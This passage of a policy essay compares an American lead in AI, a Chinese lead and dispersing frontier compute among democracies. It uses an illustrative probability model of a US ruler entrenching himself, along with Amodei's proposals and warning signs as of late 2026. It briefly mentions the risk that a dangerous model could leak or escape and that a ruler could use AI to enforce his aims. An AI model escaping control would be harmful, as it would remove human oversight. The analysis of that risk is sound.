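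Critics object that a forecast based on Xi's views treats them as permanent, even though the party's outlook has changed greatly since Mao. This objection is strong as long as a ruler's successors can choose differently after he dies, but it fails if he can instruct AI systems to keep enforcing his aims.

Other critics think a communist party would share the wealth from AI more equally than American company owners would. Xi's record gives this limited support. He promotes "common prosperity", but in 2021 he also warned against "welfarism" that encourages laziness. Chinese citizens who lost their jobs to AI would also have no way to demand more, while unemployed Americans could still vote, at least for as long as elections decided who governed.

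American leadership might also be better for foreigners if the leading country's AI served its own nation above all. The United States naturalised more than 800,000 people in fiscal year 2024, while China grants citizenship to very few. A country that outsiders can join has more reason to consider their interests, although Trump is trying to narrow who counts as an American.

### What depends on American pluralism

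These arguments for American leadership mostly assume that many people would influence how the leading country used its AI. If one person controlled the decisive systems, that person's character would matter more than the country's culture. Leaders from the same country can differ as much as Mao and Deng did, and neither American elections nor promotion within the Chinese Communist Party reliably keeps cruel people out of power. The case for preferring the United States would then depend on its ruler happening to be kinder than China's.

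The argument from moral progress favours the United States only because of its pluralism, which lets Americans criticise their society's values and replace the people who govern it. An entrenched American ruler would remove both freedoms.

America's safety advantage depends only partly on pluralism. If democracy failed, American researchers would still know how to test AI systems, though some might leave. But the public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the victim was an independent company that could announce it and because outside investigators could publish their findings. If the government merged the laboratories into a secret project and punished leaks, it could hide an accident as easily as Beijing could.

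If the United States lost its pluralism, the claim that would hold up best is that ordinary people might live tolerably under a secure and mildly generous ruler. This is also the least comforting claim, and it gives no reason to prefer the United States because it applies to both countries. The argument from moral progress would favour any country where people can still change their minds and their government, including Japan, France or Taiwan.

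## At what point would the case for concentrating AI in the United States fail?

American pluralism can weaken gradually, so a case for concentration that rests on it could fail long before the United States became a dictatorship. An American lead might become no better than a Chinese lead. Or it might still be better than a Chinese lead but worse than dispersing frontier compute among several states, each with enough to train and run advanced models under its own laws.

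These failures call for different policies. If an American lead were no better than a Chinese one, there would be little political reason to keep chips out of China. If it were better than a Chinese lead but worse than dispersal, the controls on China could stay, but keeping nearly everything else in American hands would be a mistake.

### An illustrative model

Some simple arithmetic shows which failure would come first. The numbers are guesses for the sake of illustration.

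On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, an American lead is worth 1 if American democracy survives and 0 if a ruler entrenches himself. If the probability of entrenchment is p, the expected value of an American lead is 1 − p.

Suppose a Chinese lead has a 5% chance of ending in a free China, worth 1, and otherwise leaves the party-state in place, worth 0.2 because most people might still live tolerably under it. The expected value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Suppose also that dispersal is worth 0.7, because no single ruler could control everything, but states would compete more and a dangerous model could leak or escape from more places.

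An American lead is then better than a Chinese one if p is below 0.76, but better than dispersal only if p is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the United States would be a safer leader than China but still should not hold most of the world's frontier compute.

The lower threshold depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Dispersal is worse than concentration by 0.3 if American democracy survives, and concentration is worse than dispersal by 0.7 if a ruler entrenches himself. Concentration is therefore worth the gamble only if the chance of entrenchment is below 30 percent.

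Nobody knows p, the probability of entrenchment. About six in ten declining democracies have remained democracies or soon become democracies again, and the United States probably has better odds than that, so history suggests its chance of losing democracy is below 0.4. Entrenchment is a narrower event than losing democracy, and even after Orbán had governed Hungary for sixteen years, voters removed him. Advanced AI could raise p, but past cases cannot show by how much. Someone who puts p at 0.1 and someone who puts it at 0.4 would agree that the United States is preferable to China but disagree about whether it should hold most of the compute.

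### Changing the numbers

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | US lead beats a Chinese lead while p is below | US lead beats dispersal while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| China has a 20% chance of becoming free | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| The party-state is worth 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| The party-state is worth 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
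| Dispersal is worth 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Dispersal is worth 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| A surviving American democracy is worth 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

In every row, the case for concentration fails against dispersal before it fails against a Chinese lead, but only because every row assumes that dispersal is better than a Chinese lead. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead of a year or two would be militarily decisive might expect dispersal to give China that lead. That person should value dispersal at about 0.24, which would make the two thresholds the same. Much therefore depends on whether several democracies could keep up with China after dividing their compute.

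The last row matters most to people outside the United States. A country can keep its elections and still start wars or cut off foreign users, so a Dane or a Kenyan might value an American lead at only 0.8 even if American democracy survives. Concentration would stop being the better choice for them once p passed 0.125, whereas an American official who valued the same outcome at 1 would favor it until p reached 0.3.

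### If concentration itself weakens democracy

The model so far assumes that p stays the same wherever the compute is. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful American superintelligence project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. If concentration added 0.1 to p, it would be better than dispersal only where p was otherwise below 0.2. If it added more than 0.3, dispersal would be better even for a country whose democracy was otherwise perfectly safe.

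Suppose "probably" means that p is 0.6. An American lead would then be worth 0.4, which is well below the value of dispersal but still above the 0.24 for a Chinese lead. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to oppose concentration but only a weak reason to be indifferent between the two countries.

They also expect a race to raise the risk of war. If China believed an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack data centres and chip plants before that happened, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A 10% chance of a war that destroyed everything of value would lower the two thresholds to about 0.73 and 0.22. But an American government might attack a Chinese project for the same reason, and if that risk were equal, the upper threshold would return to 0.76.

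Katzke and Futerman propose a verified agreement not to race, rather than dispersal. They think inspection would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This was easier to believe when they wrote in December 2024 than it is now that armies and ordinary businesses use models from the same few companies.

Concentration would also add less to p if several rival companies held the compute than if one secret government project did.

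### Would an American autocracy be worse than the Chinese one?

The model gives an entrenched American ruler a value of 0 and the party-state a value of 0.2, which many people would dispute.

An American autocracy might be worse than China's partly because of who would lead it. Its ruler would have overthrown a constitution he had sworn to defend, against resistance from courts, states and perhaps half the population, whereas a Chinese leader inherits an autocracy and can run it cautiously. He would also command bases in dozens of countries and several times as many nuclear warheads as China has. The takeover itself could be very violent, since the United States has more civilian guns than people.

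If the United States led in AI and its democracy failed, the world would also have no democratic superpower, since the two strongest countries would both be autocracies. A free country would still be the second power if China led and American democracy survived. This argument fails if a Chinese lead would be so decisive that American democracy could not survive it.

The party-state also deserves credit for eliminating malaria and almost ending child malnutrition in China. Both remain serious problems in India, which was no poorer than China in the 1970s.

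People who think the Chinese autocracy would be worse can point to its record. Between 1980 and 2015 the government limited many couples to one child, and officials forced large numbers of women to have abortions or sterilisations. In spring 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. No recent American government has claimed that much authority over private life. An American strongman might resemble Orbán more than Mao, and Hungarians under Orbán could travel, worship as they liked and insult the prime minister.

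The case depends on why Orbán was relatively mild. If Hungarians' expectation of freedom restrained him, an American ruler would probably be restrained as well. But Orbán also had to win elections, and he wanted money from the European Union. An entrenched American ruler would face neither limit. He would still have grown up in a free society, which might affect what he wanted, but nothing would force him to be mild. An American autocracy is therefore harder to predict than the Chinese one. Some possible rulers would be much gentler than the Chinese Communist Party, while others would be more dangerous than any Chinese leader because of the power they inherited.

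If the two autocracies were equally bad, at 0.2 each, an American lead would beat a Chinese one until p reached 0.95 and would beat dispersal until p reached about 0.38. If the American autocracy were worth 0.4 instead, a Chinese lead would never be preferable, and the threshold for dispersal would rise to 0.5. How bad an American autocracy would be therefore matters a great deal to the comparison with China but much less to the comparison with dispersal, where the case for an American lead is likely to fail first.

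### What dispersal would involve

Dispersing compute would require chips that a foreign government or its companies own outright, engineers who know how to use them, and model weights stored under local law. A data centre in Norway does not count as dispersed compute if it runs models that an American company must switch off when the US government tells it to.

The main argument for dispersal is that several democracies are unlikely to fail together. If each of four countries had a 30% chance of falling to an entrenched ruler, and the risks were independent, the chance of all four falling would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The risks are not independent, because democratic decline tends to spread and a ruler with the best AI could threaten his neighbours. Even so, any country that stayed free could shelter researchers who fled, keep developing its own models and refuse to supply the fallen countries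 with parts.

Democracies could split American compute without falling behind China. Anthropic's policy paper cited a study in which America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. If five democracies shared that amount equally, each would have a little over twice as much as China. No government has proposed such a split, and American companies would resist it. The margin would shrink quickly if the controls stayed loose.

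In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises two problems for anyone who trusts a balance of power. He warns that a lead in AI may reinforce itself until nobody can catch up, in which case AI would stay dispersed only until one country pulled ahead. He also fears a world like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where several powers hold one another in check while each crushes its own people, who have no powerful AI to resist with.

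The Orwell objection is strong against giving autocracies an equal share of compute, but much weaker against dividing it among democracies, whose citizens can still vote. If one of those democracies fell, its people would suffer just as they would under concentration, but its ruler would have a smaller share of the world's compute to use against everyone else. The danger of a runaway lead is harder to answer. If the danger is real, splitting the work into several smaller programmes would make China more likely to gain that lead first, and anyone who finds this convincing should value dispersal well below 0.7.

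Amodei is also wary of putting very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because their governments could seize them. He ranks this danger well below the threat from China, since owning a data centre does not enable a country to build better models. Still, the safety of dispersing compute depends on which countries receive the chips. Selling them to any Gulf monarchy that can pay would give compute to unaccountable governments.

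A pause for safety would also be harder to arrange, because more governments would have to agree. But more independent laboratories could check one another's systems. The value of 0.7 is a guess at how these considerations balance.

### Amodei's condition

Amodei supports arming democracies with AI because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies, but he wants them to use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies that compete in AI second, ahead of other autocracies and of AI companies such as his own. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

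His condition completely rules out using AI for mass surveillance of a country's own population or for mass propaganda aimed at it. He treats fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy as harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main worry about the weapons is that a few people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Existing law does not fully enforce these limits. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were disloyal. Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns his limits into proposals. Autonomous weapons would have to obey court orders and legislation, perhaps with judges holding an off switch, and no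 American government could use them at home. The law would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them.

No public evidence shows that the American government has used AI for mass surveillance or propaganda of the kind Amodei rules out, but the government has refused to promise that it won't. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use of Claude and blacklisted Anthropic when the company refused. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that an internal Pentagon memorandum cited the company's contacts with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court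 that upheld part of the blacklisting had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the California ruling for Anthropic but blamed Congress for passing no law on the subject. He writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Americans' privacy now depends on "the whims of private companies". Anthropic's record also shows how hard it is to separate foreign and domestic uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Claude reached classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software immigration agents use to find people to deport. That did not clearly violate Amodei's limits, but it suggests how his products could strengthen a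 repressive government at home.

### What would follow from a breach

Amodei's later essay proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. He does not explain who would decide whether a member had broken the rule, or what the others should do if that member supplied most of the chips.

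His premises suggest that the argument for supplying the United States with the best AI would fail if its government used AI to monitor its whole population. He wants to arm democracies because they resist autocracy, and that reason would no longer apply. The argument for denying chips to China would survive, because it depends on Beijing's conduct rather than Washington's. Together, these points imply that the other members should then hold more of the compute themselves. Amodei might well object that weakening the United States would help the party he fears most. That objection is sound only while p is low enough for concentration to be better than dispersal.

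A single breach would not prove that American democracy had failed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed through the press that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of nearly all Americans. The government had crossed one of Amodei's lines, or come very close, but an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful two years later, and Congress voted within weeks to end the bulk collection. A breach would be much more alarming if nobody could expose it, or if it continued after a court ordered it to stop.

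### Warning signs

People need observable events to judge whether p is rising. *120th Congress* (2026), a tracker from the news site America 2.0, offers a useful way to grade them. It rates threats to the seating of the new Congress on five levels: no evidence, rhetoric, concrete official action that courts and states are holding back, action that is causing delay, and lawful winners being blocked.

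On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the tracker's rating was "no evidence". That was generous by its own definitions, because the Justice Department had sued to block the certification of Alaska's Senate race and was appealing after a judge threw out the case. *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 7 November Trump had only shared other people's doubts. Two days later he withdrew his acceptance of the national result and claimed fraud without evidence, according to The Standard's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*. But the fraud claims did not change who won. The Democrat won in Alaska, and The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) gives the party 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House.

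The table applies the same idea to press freedom, courts, elections, elite competition and AI.

| Dimension | Warning sign | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Press | The government stops a newspaper from publishing, or imprisons a reporter for printing secrets | Has not happened |
| Press | The government uses broadcast licences to punish coverage | Attempted, and a judge blocked the reviews |
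| Courts | Officials repeatedly disobey lower courts | Has happened |
| Courts | The president openly defies the Supreme Court | Has not happened, though officials were slow to obey one order |
| Elections | The president refuses to accept a defeat | Happened in 2020 and failed; in 2026 he reversed his acceptance |
| Elections | Congress refuses to seat lawful winners | First test on 3 January 2027 |
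| Elections | The president stays beyond the end of his term | First test in January 2029 |
| Elite competition | Prosecutors pursue lawmakers for investigating or impeaching the president | Trump has ordered an investigation |
| Elite competition | Soldiers act for the president against a Supreme Court ruling | Has not happened; he withdrew the Guard from Chicago |
| AI | The government punishes a supplier for refusing surveillance or autonomous weapons | Has happened; courts are divided over its legality |
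| AI | The government uses AI to monitor Americans in bulk | No public evidence |
| AI | One person or one supplier controls most military AI | No public evidence |

The investigation of lawmakers is the newest of these signs. After the midterms, CBS News reported that Trump had ordered a Justice Department inquiry over threats to impeach him. Todd Blanche, one of the department's leaders, said "there could be" investigations of Democrats who press for oversight, according to ABC News' *Blanche says 'there could be' investigations of Dems pushing oversight probes* (2026). Charging members of Congress for using their constitutional powers would be a much stronger sign than ordering an inquiry.

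In late November, Trump successfully pushed for Jensen Huang to return as Nvidia's chief executive, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Voters delivered a rebuke. But Trump is sticking to his agenda* (2026). Influence over who runs Nvidia gives the president influence over frontier compute.

### How much each sign should count

A warning sign matters to the extent that it is more likely under a president who is heading for entrenchment than under one who isn't. Trump's fraud claims are weak evidence by this standard. He alleged millions of illegal votes even after the 2016 election, which he won, so he would probably have made such claims in 2026 whatever his plans were. His refusal to change policy after the midterms is also ambiguous, since a president could ignore voters either because he intends to rig the next election or because he will never face them again.

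Open defiance of the Supreme Court would sharply raise p, the probability of entrenchment. Suppose someone puts p at 0.15 and thinks such defiance is five times as likely if entrenchment is coming as if it isn't. The odds would rise from 15:85 to 75:85, and p would rise to 0.47, above the lower threshold but well below the upper one. An orderly transfer of both chambers on 3 January would lower p. If a president heading for entrenchment were only half as likely as another president to lose both chambers and let the winners take office, p would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08.

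Political change in China would also move the threshold at which an American lead loses its advantage over a Chinese one. If the 2027 party congress named a successor to Xi and restored limits on the leader's time in office, a 20% chance of a free China would look more plausible. That threshold would then fall to a lower p, but the comparison with dispersal would stay the same.

### Why to act before the threshold

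Nobody could safely wait until p reached 0.3, because chip plants and data centres take years to build. If p were rising by 0.03 a year and dispersal took four years, governments would have to start when p was 0.18. Evidence also arrives late. V-Dem will not publish its scores for 2026 until 2027, and judges can take months to establish that officials have disobeyed them. A president who planned to stay in power would also have strong reason to hide the plan until he was ready.

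An entrenched ruler would control American chip export licences and have no reason to approve sales that weakened him. Dispersal therefore has to come from an American government still willing to limit its own power, or from allies that still have leverage through Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese and South Korean factories. That leverage will shrink as more factories open in the United States.

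Acting early also has risks. If American democracy recovered, the allies would have given up some of their lead over China for nothing. A European government angry about tariffs might find it convenient to declare that American democracy had failed. And if the allies moved their compute together, Washington could treat this as hostile and retaliate.

These drawbacks are a reason to take the low-risk steps first. Congress could require military AI to obey court orders, buy it from several suppliers and guarantee allies access to American models. These steps would be worthwhile even if p were 0.05. The new Democratic majorities cannot do this alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto them. But he needs Congress to pass spending laws, and the current spending law expires on 11 December, according to The Rio Times' *What Happens Next After the US Midterms* (2026). Democrats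 could attach conditions on military AI to a later spending bill. Placing large amounts of compute and the weights of the best models under allied law is much harder to reverse, and could wait for a strong warning sign such as open defiance of the Supreme Court.

Allies would do better to name those signs in advance. This would make it harder for any of them to use a trade dispute as a pretext, and it might also deter the conduct. A president would have one more reason to obey the Supreme Court if he knew that defying it would cut American companies off from Dutch chipmaking machines. He might also respond by spending heavily to replace those machines, so the threat would work best while American chipmakers still depend on them.
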